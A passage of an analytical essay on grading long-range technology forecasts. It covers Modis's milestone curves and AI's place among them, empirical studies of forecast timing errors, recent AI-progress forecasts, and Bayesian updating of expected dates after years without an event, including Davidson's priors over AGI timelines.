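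In 2019 Brooks wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can tell a car what to do when it runs into difficulty. Brooks labels cases like this "hemming and hawing", a category he added in 2025 for achievements that look like the predicted event but, in his view, fall short of what companies promised. The label spares him some red marks, but he made his remark about remote operation well before the dispute, and in 2026 he relaxed the requirement. He now counts services with remote helpers when judging his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This makes his prediction easier to prove wrong, though he still expects to be right.

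By mid-2026 he had settled seven predictions early, all with dates from 2026 to 2028. Nineteen remain open, of which five are "not in my lifetime" and none of the others has a date before 2030. He has retired the long tables, but will mention each remaining prediction when its date comes up. He is also tracking five new predictions for the decade ending in 2035. Some will be harder to grade, such as the prediction that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands.

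### A rule for AI as a milestone

Applied to AI, a resolution rule might read as follows:

Conversational AI here means software that answers questions on any subject in ordinary language. It counts as a milestone if at least seven of ten historians of technology, named in advance, rank it at least as high as the Internet in a vote at the end of 2031. The milestone's date is the first year in which the share of American adults using conversational AI every week reaches the share who used the Internet in 1995. If fewer than seven historians rank it that high, the milestone has not occurred.

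The definition excludes spam filters and search engines, which used AI long before 2023. The vote is there to keep out products that are merely popular, and it comes ten years after the last exponential deadline to let fashions fade. The dating clause ties AI to the standard that Modis applied to the Internet. A rule written in 2026 can't give his 2002 forecast a clean test, because its author already knows what happened, but it does show how much depends on the dating clause. Other clauses would give other dates:

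- **2012**, for the first decisive demonstration. A neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers turned to deep learning.
- **2017**, for the key idea. Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", the design behind large language models. Brooks had predicted that the next big thing would rest on work already in print, and he identifies this paper as the one.
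- **2023**, for wide effect. Modis chose this year, and so did Brooks for his "next big thing".
- **Not yet**, for a complete cluster or a transformed economy. AI is only one of the four fields in the cluster that Modis had suggested for 2033. Brooks also warns that change spreads through the world economy at a different speed from research, hype or deployment.

Each answer has a different effect on the two forecasts for the milestone after the Internet.

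| Date of AI milestone | Years after 1995 | Against the exponential (2009) | Against the logistic (2033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17 | 3 years late | 21 years early |
| 2017 | 22 | 8 years late | 16 years early |
| 2023 | 28 | 14 years late | 10 years early |
| Not yet, at the end of 2026 | more than 31 | more than 17 years late | still open |

The 2012 date for AI marks a laboratory result, while the 1995 date for the Internet marks when it began to affect society. A defender of the exponential would prefer 2012 because it turns a clear miss into a near hit. The comparable date for the Internet is 1969, when the first computers on its predecessor, the ARPANET, exchanged a message. AI came 43 years after the Internet if both get laboratory dates, and 28 years after if both are dated by their wide effect. Both figures are closer to the logistic's 38 years than to the exponential's 13.4,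 although redating every earlier milestone in the same way would also alter the curves. The exponential is closer only if AI gets a laboratory date and the Internet doesn't, and even then four of its five milestones have not occurred.

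## How far off long-range forecasts usually are

By the end of 2026, the first milestone on Modis's exponential schedule was 17 years late and the fifth was five years late. Whether these delays count against the curve depends on how late an event can be when the forecast is sound. Researchers have measured this in two ways. Some extend curves from past dates and compare them with what followed. Others collect published predictions and check them once their dates have passed.

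### Errors that grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the first approach, using the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and polystyrene. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Without the shocks, the cost would follow an exponential curve. In a random walk, a bad year shifts the starting point for every later year, so errors accumulate, whereas the usual way of fitting an exponential assumes that each year's cost scatters independently around a fixed line.

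To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average change over the last m years, multiplied it by τ and added the result to the current value. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term accounts for shocks after the forecast. The τ²/m term accounts for error in estimating the drift, which grows in proportion to time and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front accounts for the need to estimate K as well. With only five yearly changes of data, the typical error is about 1.5K one year ahead and 14K twenty years ahead. With 33 yearly changes, the typical error twenty years ahead is about 5.9K.

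Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast each technology's cost up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond think this is because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added one constant for this persistence, chosen to match the observed errors, and the formula then fitted well at almost every horizon. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

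Their forecast for solar modules shows how wide the error band can be. A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year (μ = −0.10, K = 0.15, m = 33). Extending the trend 17 years to 2030 gives a price of about $0.15. To estimate the error, τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. The correction for persistent shocks raises this to 47.4, and multiplying by K² gives 1.07. They leave out the fraction in front because it is close to 1 with a record this long. The square root, 1.03, is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the price, so the forecast could easily be off by a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The price has about a two in three chance of falling between $0.05 and $0.42, and about a one in twenty chance of being higher in 2030 than it was in 2013.

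The same calculation also gives a timing error if we ask when the price will reach $0.15. The model gives about a one in six chance that modules are already cheaper than that in 2023, and about a one in six chance that they are still more expensive in 2047. So even if a forecast of 2030 is sound, the price could easily reach $0.15 seven years earlier or 17 years later. The possible delay is longer because uncertainty grows the further ahead we forecast.

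Transistor prices have been much steadier. They fell by about 40 per cent a year, with shocks only half the size of the drift (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24). With a record of the same length, the equivalent range is about three years early to four years late. The timing error depends on the size of the shocks relative to the drift, so a forecaster who relies on computing hardware has less excuse for a long delay than one who relies on solar power.

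Even these ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond kept a technology only if its complete record showed a significant fall in cost, which nobody could have known when the record began. They dropped nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, though a forecaster in 1960 would have had no reason to leave it out.

### Checking predictions after their dates

Falling prices are easier to forecast than new inventions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel later rated these forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation for months or years.

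Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the share of accurate forecasts at about 45 per cent. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the list, so he concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Albright's eight judges could choose "not yet" for an innovation that might still arrive, but a final rating of "not yet" does not reliably separate late forecasts from wrong ones, because it was an average of the judges' ratings. If half the judges said "okay" and half said "oops", the forecast also came out as "not yet".

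About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to computing's long record of rising capability and falling cost, which by 1967 already gave forecasters a steady trend to extend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found the same divide. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

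These scores are much higher than those in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). The project behind that paper examined 300 forecasts. Kott and Perconti report that about 38 per cent of those made up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those made further ahead. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to occur within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast had to come true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted any system that anyone, anywhere, had built and tested by 2020, however early.

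Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, similarly found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts on a subject did no better than anyone else.

Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) has the best figures on how many years a forecast usually misses by, which these hit rates don't measure. Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead in 16 documents on technology, population, energy and the economy. She could establish the outcome for 435 of them and set aside 12 whose timing errors exceeded 23 years. About 36 per cent of the rest met the 30 per cent rule, compared with 21 per cent for random guesses. Forecasts made more than 20 years ahead did as well as those made ten years ahead, without the steep decline found in the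 earlier study.

| Method | Forecasts that came true, early or late | Average size of timing error | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trends | 52 of 78 | 5.4 years | 0.6 years late |
| Trends judged without a fitted curve | 25 of 36 | 7.3 years | 0.4 years early |
| Models | 63 of 107 | 5.0 years | 1.4 years early |
| Games and scenarios | 64 of 128 | 6.7 years | 0.8 years early |
| Expert opinion | 19 of 58 | 10.1 years | 6.3 years early |

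"Early" means the event happened before its forecast date. The expert forecasts in the table come almost entirely from a single 1964 RAND study, so they are weak evidence about experts in general. Fye and colleagues had found that experts best predicted whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods best predicted when. In Mullins's sample, experts came last on both.

Both studies' conclusion that events are as likely to come early as late holds only for events that did happen. Of the roughly 270 misses in Mullins's sample, about 185 had not happened when she checked, which leaves only about 85 that happened at the wrong time. Some of the 185 were forecasts of quantities, such as a rate of economic growth, which can be wrong without being late. Others may still come true, and would then count as late. Once a forecast date passes and the event has not happened, it can only come late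 or never happen, so an even split between early and late no longer applies.

### Plateaus that came too late

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of announcing the end of growth too soon. In his 2012 chapter, Modis declared the Internet rush over. He wrote that use had reached its ceiling of 72 per cent of the population in the United States and would barely rise above 67 per cent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, it would climb from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. He expected another wave of growth once poorer countries had built the infrastructure, but only after a decade of slow growth.

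The United States and the European Union have about a tenth of the world's people, so a ceiling of 33 per cent everywhere else would have limited the share of humanity online to about 40 per cent at most. By 2024 the International Telecommunication Union put that share at about two thirds.

Some predicted plateaus do occur on time. Modis had fitted an S-curve to US AIDS deaths up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. His curve levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the 1990s, and the later data followed it closely until AIDS deaths began to fall.

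Data from before the slowdown hardly constrain an S-curve's ceiling. In an example from Modis, an S-curve fitted to world population since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, more than 200 times the present population, and he puts the uncertainty at up to 75 per cent either way. An S-curve fitted to the twentieth century alone is already flattening.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) gives more examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. The most recent example uses data from METR, a research group that tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, the business school, fitted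 several curves to this data and predicted that growth would soon flatten. The next model released scored well above their curve.

The essay proposes Lindy's law as a default for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so the chance that it would end within two more was 2/9, or 22 per cent. Dating it from 2017 lowers this to 18 per cent. The rule is crude, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that the trend is bending now.

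Modis has the same burden, because the failure of the exponential schedule doesn't show that his predicted plateau is right. His logistic curve peaks near the end of his data, where the Wharton team and the United Nations also placed the bends in theirs.

### Two years of AI forecasts

AI forecasters recently had a chance to see both kinds of error within a few months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events). Many of the figures come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd was a member of the panel and also scored his own forecasts.

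He had expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most of the panel expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with an 80 per cent success rate, METR's stricter measure, by the end of 2026. It did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

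The largest error was in a forecast about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. That error is bigger than any in the sample Mullins analysed, and it came from specialists forecasting their own field.

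Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change was temporary. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by a steady number of points, but early on they tend to multiply. A doubling from 2 to 4 per cent is then followed later by a doubling from 10 to 20, not a rise from 10 to 12.

These misses are correlated because the same acceleration raised the mathematics scores, the task lengths and the revenue. A forecaster who didn't foresee it was bound to be wrong about all three. Although these gains came earlier than forecast, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now.

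Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months took between six and 18. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that forecasters published in 2025, was also too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. A development that the scenario placed a year ahead takes about 18 months at 65 per cent, and 16 months at 75 per cent. The scenario was still closer to events than most of the cautious forecasts.

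### A margin for late events

The 52 fitted-trend forecasts that came true in Mullins's sample are the best guide to how far off a date from a fitted trend might be. Their errors had a standard deviation of about seven years, and half were smaller than 4.5 years. About three quarters of the errors were within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon. A standard deviation of seven years is therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasts made 20 or 25 years ahead, but it is larger than needed for shorter ones.

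A bell curve of that width underestimates how often very large errors occur. Across all methods, the 12 forecasts that Mullins set aside are about 5 per cent of those that came true, and all 12 missed by more than 23 years. Under the bell curve, only about one in a thousand would miss by that much. The table combines the bell curve with these large misses and counts all 12 as late, which is the assumption most favourable to a forecast whose date has passed.

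| Years after the forecast date | Chance that a sound forecast is still unfulfilled |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 15 | 6% |
| 20 | 5% |

By this measure, a five-year delay is ordinary, and only about one sound forecast in twenty would still be unfulfilled after 17 years. The last rows are the least reliable, because they are based on a dozen cases and leave out events that had not happened when Mullins checked but will one day.

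When a forecast has a driver, the driver's own record is a better guide than this general table. A forecaster can calculate the spread from the driver's drift and shocks, as in the solar example, and then add the uncertainty about the level the driver must reach for the event to occur. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error in that level shifts the date by nearly seven years, more than the shocks to transistor prices contribute over 17 years.

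Milestones like Modis's have no such driver. They are also much rarer and vaguer than the events forecast in these studies, most of which concerned things like city populations, satellites and oil use. Even with those, Mullins could settle only 57 per cent of the forecasts. Nobody has a sample of several hundred forecasts about events on the scale of the printing press, so the spread could well be wider than seven years. A defender of the exponential may reasonably ask for a wider margin, but has to name a figure, because a forecast with no limit on lateness could never fail.

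Modis's five dates also came from one curve. If the first milestone is ten years late, the next four will probably be late for the same reason, so multiplying five separate chances from the table would count the same delay five times.

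## Updating on years without the event

An empty stretch counts against a forecast only if some rival forecast made that stretch more likely. Let Q(t) be the probability, under a given forecast, that t years pass without the event. For two forecasts, E and L, Bayes's rule gives

odds of L against E after t empty years = odds before × Q_L(t) / Q_E(t)

where the fraction on the right is the Bayes factor.

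Q(t) follows from the hazard rate h. Cut the t years into many short intervals of length Δ. If the event has not happened yet, it misses the next interval with probability 1 − hΔ. If h never changes, multiplying these probabilities together gives, as the intervals shrink,

Q(t) = e^(−ht)

and the average wait is 1/h. Such a wait is called memoryless, because the average time still to come is the same however long the wait has already lasted.

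### Five dates but only one wait

Modis's exponential forecast had five milestones due between 2009 and 2021. Suppose each had an 80 per cent chance of occurring on time. If the five were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and five misses would all but rule out the forecast.

The same arithmetic gives odd results along the way. In 2020 Modis counted three missing milestones, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 125. The 23 years before 2018 had reduced the probability only that far, but two more milestones were due by 2021, so three years without one after 2018 would make it 25 times smaller.

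But the dates are not independent, because there cannot be a 30th milestone before there is a 29th. Given that number 29 has not arrived, the absence of numbers 30 to 33 is certain, so the probability of missing all five is

P(no 29) × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1

The 26 years from 1995 to 2021 test only one predicted wait, from the Internet to the next breakthrough. Modis predicted it would last 13.4 years on the exponential curve and 38 on the logistic. If we treat these as the averages of memoryless waits, the probability of no breakthrough in 26 years is e^(−26/13.4), or 0.14, under the exponential and e^(−26/38), or 0.50, under the logistic. The Bayes factor is about 3.5 in favour of the logistic.

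A memoryless wait is very irregular, with a standard deviation as large as its average. Milestones may keep better time than that. A common way to model a more regular wait is the gamma distribution with shape 4, which describes four memoryless stages in a row, each lasting a quarter of the total on average. The event has not happened if fewer than four stages are complete, so

Q(t) = e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = 4t / average wait

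The standard deviation is now half the average, or 6.7 years for a wait of 13.4. That is close to the seven years typical of dates from fitted trends, so shape 4 is a reasonable choice. It also suits milestones that are clusters of events because, as Li and colleagues point out, grouping several waiting stages into one "idea" generally produces a wait that is no longer memoryless.

| Year | Empty years | Memoryless: exponential, logistic | Bayes factor | More regular: exponential, logistic | Bayes factor |
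|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 14 | 0.35, 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.40, 0.94 | 2.3 |
| 2012 | 17 | 0.28, 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.25, 0.89 | 3.5 |
| 2021 | 26 | 0.14, 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.05, 0.71 | 14 |
| 2026 | 31 | 0.10, 0.44 | 4.5 | 0.02, 0.59 | 33 |

The last row leaves AI out of the list of milestones. Suppose someone began 80 per cent sure of the exponential forecast and gave the logistic the other 20 per cent. By 2021, a factor of 3.5 against the exponential would lower their confidence in it to 53 per cent, and a factor of 14 would lower it to 22 per cent. The faulty figure of 1 in 3,000 would have lowered it to about 0.1 per cent.

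If waits are memoryless, each year without the event multiplies the odds in favour of the logistic by only 1.05, and the combined factor would not reach 20 until 2057. If waits are regular, the factor more than doubles between 2021 and 2026, but this higher figure depends heavily on how often forecasts run very late. If 5 per cent of sound forecasts run decades late, as Mullins's sample suggests, the absence of the event to 2021 has a probability of about 0.10 under the exponential instead of 0.05, and the factor drops from 14 to about 7.

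The starting date matters too. Modis published in 2002, when seven of the years without the event had already passed. A reader whose initial odds accounted for those years should not count them again, so that reader's factors for 2021 are 2.5 and 12.

### If AI was the milestone

Modis now dates a milestone to 2023. If he is right, we have to explain 28 years without a milestone followed by one in 2023. The probability of that observation (strictly, its probability per year) is the chance of 28 years without a milestone multiplied by the hazard rate at the end of them.

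For memoryless waits, the likelihood of the event arriving when it did is 0.124 × 1/13.4, or 0.0092, under the exponential forecast and 0.479 × 1/38, or 0.0126, under the logistic. The years without the event favour the logistic by a factor of 3.9, but the arrival favours the exponential by 38/13.4, or 2.8, because the exponential's hazard rate is higher. Together they favour the logistic by a factor of about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. With the more regular waits, the factor is about 3.5.

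A new wait began in 2023. The 2002 forecasts put its length at 6.3 years under the exponential and 45 under the logistic. Three more years without a milestone raise the two factors by 2026 to about 2.1 for memoryless waits and 4.0 for regular ones. The reader who started at 80 per cent confidence in the exponential would now be at 66 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

So the decision about AI changes the result more than several extra years of waiting would. In 2026, depending on that decision, the result is either 4.5 or 2.1 for memoryless waits and either 33 or 4 for regular ones.

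Errors of judgement also weaken the evidence. The table above treats the silence as a fact, but what we have is somebody's report of silence. Take the strict judge described earlier, who overlooks a real milestone 60 per cent of the time and correctly reports silence 95 per cent of the time. Under the exponential with memoryless waits, this judge reports silence to 2021 with probability

0.95 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.65

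and under the logistic with probability 0.78. The factor falls from 3.5 to 1.2. With the lenient judge, who overlooks only 10 per cent of real milestones but announces a false one 40 per cent of the time, it is 2.1. Better knowledge of the waits does not help much here, because most of the strict judge's reports of silence under the exponential come from milestones that the judge missed.

### Less hope overall, more hope for the next drawer

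People who have waited a long time for something often feel both that it must be close and that it may never come. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses the example of a lost letter to explain how both feelings can be correct.

An assistant has put the letter in a desk with eight drawers, or so you believe with 80 per cent confidence. If it is in the desk, each drawer is equally likely. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing. Writing L₀ for the starting confidence, n for the number of drawers and i for the number already searched, Bayes's rule gives

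chance that the letter is in the desk = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

The only one of their subjects to get both answers right used a simpler method, imagining ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them drawers and two outside the desk. After seven empty drawers, three places are left, and only one is a drawer. The chance that the letter is in the desk has therefore fallen from 80 per cent to one third, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 per cent to one third.

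The rise depends on remembering which drawers are empty. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who picks a drawer at random each time and may search the same one twice, and in that case both chances fall.

| Failed searches | In the desk | In the next drawer | In the desk, forgetful search | In the next drawer, forgetful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
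| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

If the letter is in the desk, the careful search has a rising hazard rate because fewer drawers remain after each failure, while the forgetful search has a constant one. The overall chance of finding the letter also falls faster in the careful search, because each failure rules out a drawer for good.

Few people get this right unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the desk problem and a matching problem about a late-night bus. Of these, 35 saw that overall hope falls, 27 saw that hope for the next drawer or the next five minutes rises, and only 12 saw both. Nobody gave the correct set of numbers for either problem. In two thirds of the answers, the student kept one of the two probabilities fixed, for instance by insisting that the probability of the letter being in the desk was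 80 per cent "and that's it". Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics lessons were partly to blame. Students learn that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some of them go on to ignore evidence that does matter.

Drawing the two missing places as locked drawers helped a lot. A third of one group of 54 people then solved the desk problem, and more than half the answers in a second group of 109 were right. But nobody in either group could apply the method to the bus problem.

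A believer in the exponential forecast is in much the same position as the person at the desk, except that there is no last drawer. Suppose the waits are regular and the two forecasts start at even odds. By 2021, the probability that the exponential forecast is true has fallen from 50 to 7 per cent. If it is true, the believer is right that a milestone is more imminent than before, with an 18 per cent chance within the next year compared with 13 per cent in 2009. But the chance that the forecast is true and a milestone arrives within the next year is 7 per cent of 18 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent, down from 4 per cent in 2009.

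### A hazard that rises with the calendar

The exponential forecast can also be read in a way that makes the years without a milestone count much more heavily against it. In this reading, the pace depends on how many milestones have already happened, so until number 29 arrives, the process stays at the stage where the average wait is 13.4 years. This fits Modis's method, since he plotted complexity against the milestone's number rather than the date.

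A forecaster with an independent driver cannot assume this. If growing computing power brings milestones about, it goes on growing during an empty stretch, and the hazard rate should climb with it. On Modis's exponential curve the frequency of milestones varies as 1/(t* − t), with t* about 25.3 years after 1995. To get one milestone on average each time the remaining time shrinks to 0.47 of its former length, the constant in front has to be 1/ln(1/0.47), or 1.32. Adding up this hazard gives

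Q(t) = ((25.3 − t) / 25.3)^1.32

If the forecast is right, the probability of no event up to 2009 is 34 per cent, almost the same as for the memoryless wait. It then drops to 13 per cent by 2015 and 2 per cent by 2019, and reaches zero during 2020. If the event has still not occurred after that, the forecast is ruled out however probable it seemed at the start, unless t* was uncertain or something slowed the driver.

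The two readings give the same predictions as long as milestones arrive on schedule, and differ only when one doesn't. A forecaster should say beforehand which reading applies, because "The next milestone is late, so the later ones are late too" is a fair defence only on the first reading.

### How fast an expected date slips

Suppose we still believe a forecast after some empty years. The expected date has to move, and the hazard rate determines how far. Let R be the expected remaining wait. Over the next short interval Δ, either the event happens (with probability hΔ) or we face whatever wait is expected after that. So

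R(now) ≈ Δ + (1 − hΔ) × R(after Δ)

which means that R changes by about (hR − 1)Δ if the interval is empty. The expected date is today's date plus R. It therefore slips by

h × R years for every empty year.

While the event has not occurred, its expected date slips at a rate of hR years per year, where h is the hazard rate and R is the expected remaining wait. If the wait is memoryless, R = 1/h, so the date slips by a full year per year. If the event is equally likely at any time up to a fixed deadline, h is one divided by the time left and R is half the time left, so the date slips by six months per year. A train that always keeps to a known timetable has zero hazard until it is due, so its expected arrival time doesn't move.

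In *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, Sornette and Knopoff derived an equivalent test to determine whether a long quiet period on a fault means that the next earthquake is further off. They found that the answer depends on the tail of the distribution of waiting times, meaning how the probability of very long waits falls as they get longer.

| Tail of the distribution | Examples | Slip late in the wait |
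|---|---|---|
| Thinner than an exponential's | uniform; Weibull with exponent above 1 | less than a year per year |
| Exponential | memoryless wait with a known average | exactly a year per year |
| Fatter than an exponential's | log-normal; power law; Weibull with exponent below 1 | more than a year per year |

If waits follow a log-normal distribution, each year without the event pushes the expected date back by less than a year at first and by more than a year later on. If they follow a power law but can never exceed some maximum, the expected remaining time eventually shrinks instead of growing. Sornette and Knopoff warn that the waits observed so far cannot establish such a maximum, since the next one may be longer.

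In the records that *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence* analyses, the expected remaining wait for the next earthquake grows as the quiet period lengthens. Intuition favours the first row instead, because stress builds up on a fault until it breaks. A plausible story about mounting pressure is therefore a weak reason to expect an overdue event soon. The same applies to breakthroughs that are supposed to follow from growing computing power.

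We can calculate how far the expected date slips for Modis's two forecasts. If we give them even odds in 1995, the expected wait is the average of 13.4 and 38 years, or 25.7 years, which puts the next milestone in late 2020. Suppose none has come by 2021 (again leaving AI aside).

If waits are memoryless, the exponential now has a weight of 22 per cent and the logistic 78 per cent. The expected remaining wait is 0.22 × 13.4 + 0.78 × 38, or 32.5 years, so over 26 years the expected date has slipped by 33 years, to 2053. If waits are regular, the weights are 7 and 93 per cent, and the expected remaining wait is 4.7 years under the exponential and 20.2 years under the logistic. The expected date is then 2040, a slip of 19 years.

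In the memoryless case, a year without the event moves each forecast's predicted date exactly one year later, but it moves the combined forecast's date about 15 months later. The extra three months or so arise because the year without the event makes the slower forecast more credible, which increases its weight in the combination.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) generalises this last result. It shows that the Lindy effect, the pattern behind Lindy's law, can arise with a constant hazard rate, or even a rising one, provided that we are uncertain how large the rate is. This is because a long quiet period is evidence that the rate was low all along. People often assume that the effect requires a rate that falls with age.

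Estimating the rate from past gaps also makes the expected wait grow as time passes without an event. Suppose we have observed two complete gaps of 46 years each and assume the process is memoryless. The natural estimate of the average gap is the total time observed divided by the number of events, or (46 + 46)/2 = 46 years. After 26 more years without an event, the estimate rises to (46 + 46 + 26)/2 = 59 years. Sornette and Knopoff note that the process is memoryless only if its average is known in advance.

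The oldest rule for an unknown rate comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed a fixed chance of success p on each trial and treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n failures in a row, each value of p has a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ. Its average is then

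∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The chance of success on the next trial is 1 in 2 at the start, 1 in 3 after one failure, and 1 in 28 after 26 failures.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and no more expensively. He counted each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 as a trial, which gave 64 failures by 2020 and a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the rule gives AGI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

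Davidson rejects this estimate. A rule that starts at one half implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of finishing within a year and a 91 per cent chance of finishing within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which should be irrelevant. The ten-year chance rises to 99 per cent with monthly trials and falls to 83 per cent with two-year trials.

His repair is to choose the starting point from experience with other ambitious projects, and he calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, the chance after n failures is

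1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how stubborn the starting estimate is. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. Davidson favours a value of 1 or slightly less for v and puts N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central figure. Sixty-four failures then reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, and AGI has a 4 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

A starting yearly chance of 1/100 would drop to 1/164, a fall of 39 per cent, while one of 1/1,000 would drop to 1/1,064, a fall of only 6 per cent. Failure lowers the estimate most for people who expected quick success, which is why Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI by 2020 was weak evidence against its arrival by 2036. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent must have expected, before the research began, that it would probably take centuries.

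Each percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for AI, can also count as a trial, instead of each calendar year. Many more trials then fall before 2036, and the central estimates of the probability of AGI by that year are 8 and 15 per cent respectively. Davidson combined the different versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8 per cent, though he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. None of these is a current forecast, because he was asking how much past failure should count and deliberately left out all evidence about how close researchers were. A great deal of such evidence has appeared since 2021.

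We can do the same for Modis's forecasts. The first-year chance of a milestone is still 1/13.4 for the exponential and 1/38 for the logistic, but we now treat each as a rough estimate with v = 1. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the probability of n years in a row without a milestone is (N − 1)/(N + n − 1). For 26 years, that is 0.32 under the exponential and 0.59 under the logistic, a Bayes factor of only 1.8 in favor of the logistic. Counting AI as the milestone of 2023 lowers the factor to 1.1.

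The same 26 years thus give a factor of 14, 3.5 or 1.8, depending on how definite the two forecasts were. A forecaster who was unsure of the rate loses less credibility when the event doesn't occur, but had also claimed less. No forecaster may publish the definite version and switch to the vague one after the date has passed.

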